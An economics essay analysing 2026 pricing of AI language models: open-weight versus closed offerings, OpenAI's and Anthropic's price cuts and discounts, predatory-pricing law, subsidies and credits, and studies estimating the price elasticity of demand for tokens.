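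Other companies give a model away to sell something customers need along with it. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. Amazon rents out servers and designs its own AI chips, so it can earn money whenever a customer runs Ergo on its cloud. Chip makers have a similar interest in other companies' open models, and Huawei has announced that K3.1 Pro can run on its Ascend chips. A host's serving costs are revenue for the companies that supply its servers, so these suppliers can do well even if hosts earn almost nothing.

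### When the open model is expensive

The economist Mert Demirer and co-authors estimate that open-weight models are about 90% cheaper than comparable closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, however, launched at the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, as Willison pointed out: $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. That was a third less than K3, but Huxiu calculated that a million input tokens plus a million output tokens cost 16 times as much as on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at off-peak rates.

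Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model produced 150 million output tokens on the company's tests, compared with a median of 87 million, and cost $2.11 per task. GPT-6 Astra had cost $3.26 per task in September. Astra's list price was five times K3.1 Pro's, but its price per task was only about one and a half times as high, if the tests changed little in between.

An open model priced at $2 and $10 limits closed prices much less than one sold at serving cost. In the formula for the closed seller's highest price, *p* is what customers pay for the open model, including the host's margin and any share for the developer. Together AI's matching price for K3.1 Pro shows that releasing the weights doesn't guarantee *p* will fall quickly.

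For valuable work, even a large cut in the price of an open model would have little effect on which model is worth buying. Summarizing the law firm's contract costs 3 cents on Kimi K3.1 Pro and 12 cents on Claude Fable 5.2. At $120 an hour, 9 cents pays for 2.7 seconds of a lawyer's time, so Fable is worth the extra 9 cents if its summary saves the lawyer three seconds of checking. If competition among hosts cut Kimi's price to 1 cent, Fable would need to save about 3.3 seconds.

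A closed model can also limit the price of an open-weight one. GPT-6.2 Sol costs the same per token as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and scores 57 to Kimi's 46 on the current Artificial Analysis index. A buyer who trusts that index has no reason to choose Kimi on price, so GPT-6.2 Sol now limits what Moonshot can charge. Kimi's score on the previous version of the index would have made it a strong constraint on the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

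Open weights put the most pressure on prices for simple work, where many models are good enough and *V* − *v* is close to zero. Summarising a contract costs 0.15 cents with GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5, and 0.21 cents with V4.1 Flash at DeepSeek's off-peak price. But Morph's October price for V4.1 Flash was only 0.07 cents. *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the older V4 Flash from a host called OpenInference at rates that come to 0.03 cents per contract, though at only 15 tokens a second. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI match DeepSeek's own prices, companies that never paid to train a model can still undercut them.

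## What price cuts and subsidies reveal

On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80%, only three weeks after it went on general sale. OpenAI said it had made its models more efficient to run and was passing on the savings, while Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* pointed to pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models. The reason matters to customers who build software around a price, because the price will probably stay low if it fell because the model costs less to run, but may rise again if it was cut to attract customers.

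### Five explanations of a price cut

Take a seller that charges $1 for a million tokens and spends 60 cents serving them.

The seller's costs may have fallen. If serving now costs 48 cents and the seller charges 80 cents, it still keeps 40% of the price. How much of the saving it passes on depends on how its customers respond to price. If their elasticity is the same at every price, the best price under the markup rule is a fixed multiple of cost, so both fall by the same percentage. On the straight demand line in Hao and Merrill's model, the best price is (*A* + *c*)/2, so the seller passes on only half of each cent it saves. The price doesn't fall by a larger percentage than the cost in either case.

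A rival may have forced the cut. If another company starts selling an equally good model for 80 cents, the seller has to lower its price to match. Serving still costs 60 cents, so the seller's margin shrinks to 25%.

The seller may be pricing below cost to win customers. At 50 cents it loses 10 cents on every million tokens, which can be worthwhile if the customers stay until the price rises or the cost of serving falls.

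A seller that cuts its price may have idle capacity. A server that the seller has already rented costs little more to run full than half empty, so a short promotion can pay even at a price that wouldn't cover the rent.

Or the seller may be trying to drive a rival out of business so that it can charge more later. Economists and lawyers call this predation.

| Explanation | How long the cut lasts | What it covers | Margin | Later prices |
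|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Permanently | Every model that became cheaper to serve | Roughly unchanged | Stay low |
| Response to a rival | As long as the rival's offer does | Models with close competitors | Falls | Follow the rival's |
| Below-cost pricing to win customers | Until customers settle or money runs out | New or growing customers | Negative at first | Rise, unless costs fall first |
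| Idle capacity | Until the servers fill up | Quiet hours, slow tiers, promotions | Falls, but total profit rises | Return to the old level |
| Predation | Until the rival leaves | The products the rival sells | Negative | Rise above the old level |

A price cut can have several causes at once. For example, a seller's costs may fall, but it may pass on the saving only because a rival's offer forces it to. Pricing below cost to win customers looks just like predatory pricing while the low price lasts. But it can be profitable even if every competitor survives, whereas predatory pricing is profitable only if competitors leave and stay away.

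### The legal test for predation

In the United States, a company that accuses a competitor of predatory pricing must prove that the competitor's prices are below an appropriate measure of its own costs, and that the competitor has a realistic prospect of recouping its losses later through higher prices. The Supreme Court set out both requirements in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993).

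The case involved Liggett, a small tobacco company that had built up a business in unbranded cigarettes. Brown & Williamson responded by selling its own at heavily discounted prices. The Court accepted that a jury could find those prices below cost for 18 months. Liggett still lost because it couldn't show that Brown & Williamson was likely to recover its losses.

The Court didn't say which measure of cost to use. Many lower courts use average variable cost, which counts only the costs that rise with output. That excludes training, and perhaps rent if the seller has a long lease. On the server from the earlier examples, a million tokens cost 67 cents in rent and 7 cents in electricity at full load. A seller charging 50 cents would lose money, but it could argue that its price was seven times its variable cost. Its accuser would reply that the seller had rented extra servers to meet demand,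 so the rent on those servers should count.

Recouping the losses would be hard in the market for cheap models. A company that lost $10 million a month for a year would need to earn over $120 million extra afterwards, before new competitors arrived. But when a developer of open-weight models fails, its weights remain available, and any host with suitable chips can keep selling access to them. Google and Meta could also survive a price war far longer than a small company could. Predation is easier to imagine at the frontier, where a newcomer has to pay for training first, but prices are also highest there.

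### OpenAI's cuts of July 2026

OpenAI's July price cuts varied widely across its three GPT-5.6 models. The table lists them alongside the nearest competing offers at the time, with input and output prices per million tokens.

| Model | Old price | New price | Cut | Competing offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | 80% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, $0.25 / $1.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | 20% | Claude Sonnet 5, $2 / $10 |
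| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $5 / $30 | none | Claude Opus 5, $5 / $25 |

OpenAI reported that using Sol to rewrite the software that runs its models helped reduce the cost of serving them by 20%, and that Sol's experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If these gains are separate, the cost of a token fell to about 70% of its old level (0.8 ÷ 1.15).

A 30% fall in serving cost is enough to explain Terra's 20% price cut, but not Luna's 80%. It would save OpenAI at most 30 cents per dollar of Luna's old price, and the cut was 80 cents. The new price would cover the new serving cost only if OpenAI's margin had been at least 71% of the old price. That is possible for a small model, but then most of the cut came out of OpenAI's margin.

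Efficiency is also a poor explanation for which prices were cut. The new software presumably reduced the cost of serving Sol too, yet Sol's price stayed the same. Competition is a better explanation. Luna had launched at the same input price as Anthropic's cheapest model, and the cut put its input and output prices exactly 20% below those of Google's Flash-Lite. DeepSeek's V4 Flash was cheaper still, at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output.

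Press reports from before the announcement support the same conclusion. Quartz wrote that OpenAI had been considering price cuts in June, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called costs "a huge issue". Two weeks before the cuts, Chang (2026) reported in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* that the company was considering cutting the price of its flagship model by 75% to counter Claude and cheap Chinese models. OpenAI may already have known about its efficiency gains by then, so they could still have been a reason for the cuts. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026), customers from Silicon Valley to Europe were switching to Chinese models to save money.

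OpenAI also hoped to sell more. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that lower costs make more work worth doing, and that wider adoption brings in revenue for the next round of research and computing. A company might also make such a cut because it had set the launch price too high. If enough customers respond, a lower price earns more even when neither costs nor competitors have changed. Use of Luna did rise sharply after the cut.

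Predatory pricing is the least likely explanation, because Luna's output still cost more than four times as much as V4 Flash's, and a company can't drive out a rival by charging more for a similar product.

### The three-month discount on Sol

On 21 August, OpenAI also cut Sol's price for three months, to $4 for input (20% less) and $20 for output (33% less), as Reuters' *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for frontier GPT-5.6 Sol model* (2026) reported. Sol had cost the same as Claude Opus 5 for input and more for output. The cut made it exactly 20% cheaper for both, the same gap that OpenAI had opened between Luna and Flash-Lite.

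The discount applied to the API and to credits for ChatGPT Work and Codex, two OpenAI products that use agents. It didn't raise the usage allowances in the monthly Plus, Pro and Business plans. The announcement, posted on OpenAI's forum in *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol* (VeitB, 2026), attributed the discount to improved efficiency. One subscriber replied that OpenAI should have raised those allowances by 20% instead of making people buy credits.

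A response to Anthropic explains the discount's end date and its restriction to API customers better than lower costs alone. With lower costs alone, OpenAI would not have needed an end date and could also have given subscribers larger allowances. API customers can send their next request to another company, while subscribers have already paid for the month, so OpenAI had most to gain from cutting the API price. The end date let it return to the old price if the discount failed to attract enough business.

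Idle capacity is another possible explanation. In July, OpenAI had temporarily lifted one of its usage limits for subscribers, while Anthropic was still worried about having enough chips. A company with spare servers might well offer a discount for a few months, but OpenAI hasn't published how full its servers were.

The end date hardly mattered, because on 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10, half the discounted price of its predecessor.

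OpenAI also ran a smaller promotion from 17 August to 18 September, offering 50% off GPT-5.6 Sol through two intermediaries, OpenRouter and Vercel AI Gateway, but not through its own API. *The Token Price Became a Timetable* (paddo, 2026) quotes SemiAnalysis as saying that the two make up a negligible share of OpenAI's traffic. But OpenRouter publishes rankings of the models its customers use, and many analysts rely on them. SemiAnalysis guessed that OpenAI wanted to look more popular in those rankings. OpenAI may just have wanted to win over developers who buy through routers. Because of the discount, OpenRouter's figures for those weeks are a poor guide to how popular Sol was at its normal price.

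### Flagship prices through 2026

The best models cost more at the end of 2026 than in early April, although news reports described the second half of the year as a price war.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's flagship | Anthropic's flagship |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | GPT-5.4, $2.50 / $15 | Claude Opus 4.6, $5 / $25 |
| End of April | GPT-5.5, $5 / $30 | Claude Opus 4.7, $5 / $25 |
| Mid-July | GPT-5.6 Sol, $5 / $30 | Claude Fable 5, $10 / $50 |
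| End of August | GPT-5.6 Sol, $4 / $20 | Claude Fable 5, $10 / $50 |
| Mid-September | GPT-6 Astra, $10 / $50 | Claude Fable 5.1, $10 / $50 |
| Late November | GPT-6.2 Astra, $8 / $40 | Claude Fable 5.2, $8 / $40 |

Between April and November, the input price of OpenAI's flagship more than tripled, and Anthropic's flagship became 60% more expensive. Higher costs may explain part of these increases. OpenAI charged twice as much for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4 and hinted that the new model was larger, according to *deepseek is back*.

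Most of the price war took place one level down. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and within hours OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 matched Fable 5.1 and cost around 40% less to run than Opus 5. The list price fell by only 20%, so the rest of that saving must come from using fewer tokens or from cheaper cached input. Both companies said they were passing on efficiency gains. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Nolan that the two were reducing their own ability to profit from AI. Kharazian thinks investors are wrong to expect better models to keep getting more expensive.

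The table partly supports those investors, because each company introduced a new top model at twice the price of the old one. But the premium didn't last long. Once Opus 5.5 offered similar ability for $4 and $20, fewer customers had a reason to pay $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. In early November, Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, and about a week later OpenAI set the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra.

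As with Haiku and Luna, rivalry explains the matching prices better than costs do, though efficiency gains may have made the cuts affordable. If the companies had been trying to keep prices high, they could have stayed at $10 and $50, where their prices already matched.

### Introductory prices

A seller can announce from the start that a low price is temporary. Customers get time to try the model, and the seller can raise the price later without surprising them.

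Google's temporary discount on Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon ended on schedule on 1 December, which doubled their prices. Its cheaper Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash models cost $0.75 for input and $3.75 for output until 31 December, and will cost $1.50 and $7.50 from 1 January 2027. According to Google Cloud, customers receive the discount as credits worth half of what they spend. Customers who leave before using their credits may never get the full discount. Google also excludes the versions of Gemini 4 for cybersecurity work, whose buyers probably have fewer alternatives.

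Prices don't always rise when an introductory offer is due to end. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 for input and $10 for output, and planned to charge $3 and $15 from September. *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the increase in late August. By then GPT-5.6 Terra cost $2 and $12. Sonnet was slightly cheaper, but the increase would have made it 50% more expensive than Terra for input and 25% more expensive for output.

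Google had an easier decision in December, because Argon's full price only matched that of Opus 5.5. Deciding whether to raise the Flash price will be harder, because the Flash models are 25% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra at the introductory price and will be 50% more expensive at the full price. If Google goes ahead, it presumably expects customers to stay for reasons other than price, or would rather use its chips for something else.

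### The Chinese price war

DeepSeek's decision in May to make its 75% discount on V4 Pro permanent was one of several cuts by Chinese companies. Jiang (2026), in *AI for less*, described what the others did over the following weeks:

- Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, made its MiMo V2.5 model 99% cheaper in late May.
- Tencent cut the price of its Hy-MT2-Pro model by nearly 70%.
- MiniMax halved the price of its newly released M3 models.
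- Alibaba took 50% off Qwen3.7-Max for a midyear shopping festival.
- ByteDance released a smaller version of its Seedance 2.0 video model at half the price of the standard one, and offered rebates on its agent platform.

Only some of these are ordinary price cuts. Alibaba's was a seasonal promotion, and ByteDance's new model may cost less to run. Analysts told Jiang that costs were falling and that the leading Chinese models had become similar in ability, which makes it hard for any company to charge more than the others. Xiaomi's 99% cut is still far too large for lower costs alone to explain, unless the cost of serving its model also fell by 99%.

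Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, raised its prices while DeepSeek cut its own. According to 钛媒体's *涨价的智谱 vs 降价的DeepSeek*, expensive computing had split Chinese model developers between those raising prices to stay in business and those cutting them to attract more developers to their models.

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 without a price increase on 14 August, the day after DeepSeek announced that it was raising its own prices, according to 字母榜's *智谱 VS Deepseek，两条分叉的自进化树* (2026). GLM-5.3 is a further-trained version of GLM-5.2 and is the same size, 743 billion weights, so it probably costs about as much to serve. But DeepSeek's new V4 Pro was also a further-trained version of its April model, so a larger model can't be the reason DeepSeek raised its prices.

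A shortage of chips is a more plausible explanation. The Next Web's *DeepSeek breaks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surge pricing* (2026) inferred a shortage from DeepSeek's earlier plan to charge more at peak hours, and suggested that rivals might win customers by promising flat rates. DeepSeek's planned share sale is another possible explanation.

DeepSeek's price increase doesn't look like the second stage of predatory pricing, in which a company raises prices after driving out its rivals. Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent were all still selling models when DeepSeek raised its prices, and other hosts could use its published weights to undercut it. Rai reported that some commentators were talking in August about a DeepSeek "death zone" that no more expensive or less capable model could survive. However, DeepSeek partly reversed the increase within a month, and Moonshot then priced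 Kimi K3.1 Pro a third below K3 in October.

Falling American prices were also narrowing the gap with Chinese prices. Morgan Stanley found in an August research report that closed models had recently become cheaper. The bank said Chinese competition was moving from a price war to a contest over intelligence.

### Who pays for a subsidy

When a buyer pays less than its tokens cost to generate, someone else covers the difference. How long the low price can last depends partly on who covers it.

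A company without other income can sell below cost for as long as investors will buy its shares or lend it money. Friar lists private capital, product revenue and partnerships as sources of funding for OpenAI's growth, though that doesn't show that OpenAI sells any particular model at a loss. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in the summer of 2026. That gave them reason to show both fast growth, which favours low prices, and healthy margins, which favour high ones.

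A parent company can subsidise its AI models with profits from another business. Google sells advertising, Tencent sells games and Xiaomi sells phones, so each can keep its models cheap for years if it thinks they help the rest of the company. But a parent can also end the subsidy. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, shut down its GitHub Models service in the summer. It gave no reason, but Willison suspects that agents used so many tokens that free and subsidised access had become too expensive.

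Some companies charge customers less in exchange for the use of their data. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 launched in August at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, or $0.10 and $0.20 for customers who let Meta use their data to improve its products. Summarising 10,000 contracts would cost the law firm $167.50 at the normal price and $12 at the lower one. To save $155.50, the firm would have to let Meta use its clients' contracts, so it would almost certainly refuse. A shop describing its products for a public website would risk much less by sharing its data.

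Credits usually cost the seller less than their face value. At a 70% margin, a $1,000 credit costs at most $300 in computing, and nothing if the customer never uses it. Anthropic has offered start-ups a free year of its Team plan and $1,000 in credits, according to 钛媒体's *硅谷AI杀疯了，DeepSeek们的性价比还剩多少？*. Cloud companies also give start-ups credits to spend on AI models. These credits may cost the cloud company more when they are spent on another developer's model, because it may have to pay that developer in cash.

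Several Chinese cities, including Shanghai and Shenzhen, issue publicly funded vouchers that refund part of what local companies spend on computing. If a voucher covers 30% of a bill, the customer pays 70 cents of every dollar and the seller still receives the whole dollar, so the subsidy doesn't show up in the list price. When chips are scarce, sellers may capture part of the public money by raising their prices, because customers with vouchers can afford more.

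### Subscriptions and API credits

The most generous subsidies for individuals are in monthly subscriptions, which large companies can't buy. In June, Willison was paying Anthropic and OpenAI $100 a month each, and he estimated that the tokens he used from each would cost about $1,000 a month at API prices. If the margin on API prices is 70%, each company would spend $300 to serve those tokens and lose $200 a month on him. It would break even only at a 90% margin. Light users probably cover some of the loss, and investors or business customers cover the rest.

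Rivals can also compete on how much use a plan includes without changing its price. Anthropic had intended to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions in June because it was unsure whether it had enough chips. It postponed the removal more than once, and on 20 July it permanently included the model in its more expensive plans, for up to half of each user's limit. Willison attributed the change to GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave subscribers a similar model without the uncertainty. Anthropic may have had to take chips away from other work to keep up.

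In October, Anthropic began giving subscribers API credits as well: $100 a month with its Max 5x plan, $200 with Max 20x and up to $500 with a Team plan. OpenAI announced almost the same offer on 29 October for its own $100, $200 and $500 plans. A programmer who already spent $100 a month on the API could now effectively get the subscription for free. The credits expire, so subscribers can't save them up.

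Credits cost the company more than the computing they pay for if the subscriber would otherwise have bought the same tokens, because the company also loses the sale. The offer makes most sense as a way to get subscribers to build software on the API, since those whose programs succeed may keep buying tokens long after the credits run out. OpenAI's nearly identical response suggests it was also worried about losing subscribers to Anthropic.

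Generous offers also attract resellers. In July, Willison described an investigation into a market, mostly in China, where resellers offered cheap access to models by abusing free trials and other companies' unprotected chatbots, and sometimes by using stolen credit cards. So some of what a seller spends on free trials can go to people who will never become customers.

### Judging prices without cost data

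An outsider can check a company's explanation for a price cut against the cut's size and scope, as with Luna's 80% cut, and against what the company does to prices later. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly followed their cuts with further cuts, which is evidence against predatory pricing or short-lived idle capacity as the explanation.

None of this shows whether a price is below cost. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Ember have the same price for short prompts. All three might be profitable at that price, or one company might have very low costs while the other two lose money to match its price.

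Open-weight models provide more evidence about serving costs, because several companies sell the same weights. In October, Baidu charged less than half what DeepSeek had charged before its August price increase to summarise a contract with the same weights, the April version of V4 Pro. If Baidu covered its costs, DeepSeek's old price was probably above the cost of serving such a request, and any rivals who thought it was selling at a loss were wrong. But Baidu could subsidise cheap tokens with revenue from its search business, so similar prices from several independent hosts would be better evidence.

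The best public evidence of whether closed models are sold at a profit is in company accounts, which combine every model and customer. Anthropic's revenue comfortably exceeded its computing bill in the first nine months of 2026, but its accounts would look much the same whether Haiku made a small profit or a small loss, because the totals also include Fable and Opus.

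## How demand responds to price

OpenAI cut Luna's price partly to sell more of it. Whether such a cut raises profit depends on the elasticity of demand, which also determines the most profitable margin under the markup rule.

Demand for a single model is more elastic than demand for the whole market. Suppose OpenAI cuts Luna's price by 1% and sells 2% more tokens, with three quarters of the increase coming from customers who leave Google and DeepSeek and a quarter from work that nobody previously gave to a model. Luna's elasticity is then 2. If every seller cut its price by 1% at once, nobody would gain by switching and only the new work would remain, so the market's elasticity is 0.5. The market's elasticity is the right one for forecasting how many chips the industry will need.

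Demand also responds more over a year than over a week, because many customers take time to test a new model or write software for it. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, build this delay into their model of the market. If a share *ρ* of customers do not reconsider their choice in a given week, the response after *n* weeks has reached 1 − *ρ*ⁿ of its full size. For example, if a tenth of customers reconsider each week and the long-run elasticity is 2, the measured elasticity would be about 0.7 after four weeks, 1.5 after 13 weeks and 1.9 after half a year.

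### The Jevons claim

*Position* (2026), a paper on taxing tokens, recounts William Stanley Jevons's 19th-century argument that more efficient steam engines made coal power cheaper and therefore more widely used. The Jevons paradox occurs when greater efficiency raises total consumption of a resource. For AI, the claim is that cheaper tokens will lead customers to spend more on them in total, or use more computing.

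People nearly always buy more tokens when the price falls, but total spending rises only if the increase in tokens outweighs the lower price of each one. If the elasticity *ε* is the same at every price and the price falls to a fraction *r* of its old level, the number of tokens is multiplied by *r*^(−*ε*) and spending by *r*^(1−*ε*). The table shows the effect of halving the price.

| Elasticity | Tokens | Spending |
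|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times |

When the price falls, total spending rises only if the elasticity of demand exceeds one. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) applies this condition to a market where competition keeps the price equal to the cost of serving. Total spending then equals the total cost of computing, so the two rise or fall together. When a seller cuts its margin instead, each token still takes as much computing as before, so any increase in tokens raises total computing, even at an elasticity of 0.2. Luna's July price cut was largely a cut in margin.

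The response also depends on what else the customer has to pay for. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which applies Jevons's reasoning to AI systems that evaluate work, warns against treating that reasoning as a law, partly because the costs of integration and review can exceed the price of the model. Suppose a lawyer on $120 an hour spends five minutes checking each summary, and the tokens for each one cost 3 cents. A checked summary costs $10.03, and halving the price of tokens makes it 0.15% cheaper. Even if the firm ordered 3% more summaries for every 1% off that total, it would order less than 0.5% more, and its spending on tokens would almost halve. Demand would be much more sensitive to the price of tokens if the model were sorting millions of emails with nobody checking the results.

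### Price differences between hosts

The price elasticity of demand is hard to measure because better models usually cost more and also attract more customers. Simply comparing prices with sales therefore makes buyers seem barely sensitive to price.

Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing hosts that sell the same open-weight model. They collected prices and usage from OpenRouter's public pages, including each host's daily tokens since April 2025. They also used Microsoft's records of what each company bought on Azure from July 2023 to June 2025 to study how firms choose models. They estimated the elasticities only from OpenRouter's data on open-weight models, because the price of a closed model barely differs between sellers.

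Their equation for the daily tokens *Q* that a host sells of one model is

log *Q* = *β*₁ log *P* + *β*₂ log *S* + *β*₃ log *L* + *β*₄ log *C* + fixed effects

*P* is the host's input price, *S* its speed, *L* the wait for the first token and *C* the longest text it accepts. The elasticity is −*β*₁. The regression includes fixed effects for each model on each date, so a burst of interest in DeepSeek's R1 doesn't count as a response to price. It also includes fixed effects for each host's version of each model, which control for a host's lasting reputation.

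| What the estimate holds constant | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Date and model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| Model on each date, and host of each model | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The estimated elasticity doubles when the equation compares similar observations. This higher estimate has a standard error of 0.22 and a 95% range of about 0.7 to 1.5, so the elasticity could be above or below one.

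The elasticity of 1.1 is for one host's sales of one model. If a customer leaves Together AI for a cheaper host, the cheaper host's sales rise without increasing the market's total sales. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that the market's elasticity must be well below 1.1, which makes a Jevons effect unlikely in the short run. They say the effect could be larger over several years.

The reasoning is sound, but 1.1 may be too low a starting point. Under the markup rule, an elasticity of 1.11 would justify a margin of 90%, which is hard to believe of companies that rent chips to serve identical weights. A host that raises its price when its servers fill up would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. The equation also leaves out cached input prices, which can determine where an agent is cheapest to run. OpenRouter's software biases the estimate in the other direction,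 because it chooses the host for many requests, partly on price, so some of the measured response doesn't come from buyers' decisions. The researchers call their estimates preliminary and say they can't fully correct for prices that respond to demand. If the true figure for a host were 3, the market's elasticity could still exceed one.

### Buyers who trade up

The finding that open-weight models are about 90% cheaper than closed ones of equal ability comes from the same study. It compares the input prices of 152 models, controlling for their Artificial Analysis scores and other features. In one version of the analysis, open models are 87% cheaper (a coefficient of −2.00 on the natural logarithm of price), and the other versions give 85% to 91%.

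Many buyers did not choose the cheaper open models. These models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. The researchers suggest that the index misses some differences in ability, or that buyers value open models less for reasons such as privacy or weaker support.

The price of a given ability also fell very fast, but the average token did not get cheaper. A model as good as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much after two years, yet OpenRouter's customers paid an average list price of around $1 per million input tokens throughout 2025. A version of the study that Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026 explains that firms were "upgrading to more capable models as prices fall", as quoted in asator's newsletter article *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. The median score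 of the models in use, weighted by token use, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

Token counts don't show when a price cut leads customers to switch to a better model. Suppose a law firm pays $2 per million tokens for a decent model to summarize contracts, and the price of a better one falls from $4 to $2. The firm switches and sends the same contracts. Its token use and its bill stay the same, so its demand looks completely unresponsive to price, even though the price cut led it to switch and get better summaries.

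Users traded up only to a point. In December 2025, nine tenths of tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less, even though the best available scored over 0.7. The average score was 0.51 for models used for programming and 0.32 for those used for translation.

### The flat line across models

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *State of AI*, a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They plotted each model's usage against the average price its customers paid, both on logarithmic scales, and fitted a line. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, so they concluded that demand is relatively inelastic.

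Each point on the chart is a different model, so the line shows whether cheap models are more popular than expensive ones. It implies an elasticity of about 0.06, but that figure doesn't measure how usage responds when a model's price changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at $1.96 per million tokens, had roughly 9,000 times the usage of Qwen 2 7B, a small model that cost 5 cents. That doesn't mean Anthropic would have lost customers by cutting its price.

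Two models can sell the same amount at very different prices even when customers of both respond strongly to price. Suppose one costs $1 and sells 100 units, while the other costs $10 but is so much better that it also sells 100. A line through these two points is flat, but if each model has an elasticity of 2, halving either one's price would quadruple its sales. Aubakirova and colleagues say they don't attempt to analyse causality, but their discussion of pricing power goes further than the chart allows.

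Zhang and colleagues make a similar comparison but adjust for ability, speed, developer and other differences. They estimate an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model. They tried to isolate the effect of a price shock, the arrival of DeepSeek's cheap V3 and R1 models in January 2025, but the same calculation gave much the same answer for all the other eight-week windows in their data. They acknowledge that their method was picking up persistent price differences between models rather than a reaction to DeepSeek. If expensive models have advantages that the data don't record, 0.7 is too low.

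The elasticity estimate of 0.7 is also doubtful because it implies that sellers could have made more profit by raising prices. At that elasticity, a seller that raised its price by 1% would lose only 0.7% of its sales, so it would take in more money and spend less on chips. A company maximising its profit would keep raising the price until the elasticity exceeded one. Either sellers were deliberately charging less than they could, or the estimate is too low.

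The effect of price on demand is hard to measure because prices hardly ever change. In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a New York University thesis, Lisk (2026) found that only 0.02% of the price variation in his data came from changes to an individual model's price. He therefore grouped models by developer and class, such as all of Google's cheap models, because a group's average price moves more. That average also moves when customers shift between models in the group, so it can fall without anyone cutting a price. His elasticity estimate of 0.78 depends heavily on the assumed size of the market. He assumed it was twice OpenRouter's volume, and assuming one and a half times instead raises the estimate to 1.10.

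Lisk's result on switching is more robust. When one group's price rose, the percentage gain in sales was about 15 times as large for other groups of the same type (open or closed) as for groups of the other type. This ratio barely changed when he varied the assumed market size. A price cut by DeepSeek may therefore take more business from Alibaba than from Anthropic.

### Where a new model's customers come from

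Model launches can also show how demand responds to price, because a cheap new model changes what buyers can get for their money even if existing prices stay the same. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracks daily use on OpenRouter around three launches between January and April 2025.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped immediately, while use of GPT-4o and DeepSeek continued as before. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not especially capable, quickly overtook every comparable model, none of which visibly lost use. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew without an obvious drop in use of any other model, though the version available was free and had usage limits. In all three cases, adoption levelled off within a few weeks. Fradkin concluded that some launches mostly replace an older model and others expand the market.

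Demirer and colleagues later added a case that involves price more directly. In August 2025, xAI launched Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap programming model, and made it free in the popular coding app Roo Code. Within a week, the model had a very large share of OpenRouter's tokens, while use of competing models stayed on trend.

A launch can expand the market while taking share from the models already in it, and these charts can hide that substitution when the platform is growing quickly. If a rival would have grown by 10% that month but stayed level because customers tried Grok instead, the chart shows no loss. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its first month, and that newer models from other developers take four fifths of the lost share. Yet the typical model still on sale a year later earned only 8% less than before, because the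 platform's revenue had grown about twelvefold.

Customers also spread their work across models, at least when an app's users are taken together. Fradkin found a mix of models in use on the coding apps Cline and Roo Code and on two chat apps. Individual firms in the Azure records did this less. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still sent over 90% of their tokens to one model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. A firm that has already tried a second model can switch to it quickly when its price falls, but few firms seem to have been dividing their work by price.

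### Half-price Terra and Luna

In the summer of 2026, two existing OpenAI models became much cheaper. From 27 July to 14 August, customers who bought GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna through OpenRouter paid half of OpenAI's list price, and OpenAI also cut the list prices on 30 July. Sol stayed at its list price, which made it a natural comparison. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use during the promotion with average daily use from 8 to 26 July.

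| | Terra | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input / output price at launch | $2.50 / $15 | $1 / $6 | $5 / $30 |
| Price paid, 27–29 July | $1.25 / $7.50 | $0.50 / $3 | $5 / $30 |
| Price paid, 30 July–14 August | $1 / $6 | $0.10 / $0.60 | $5 / $30 |
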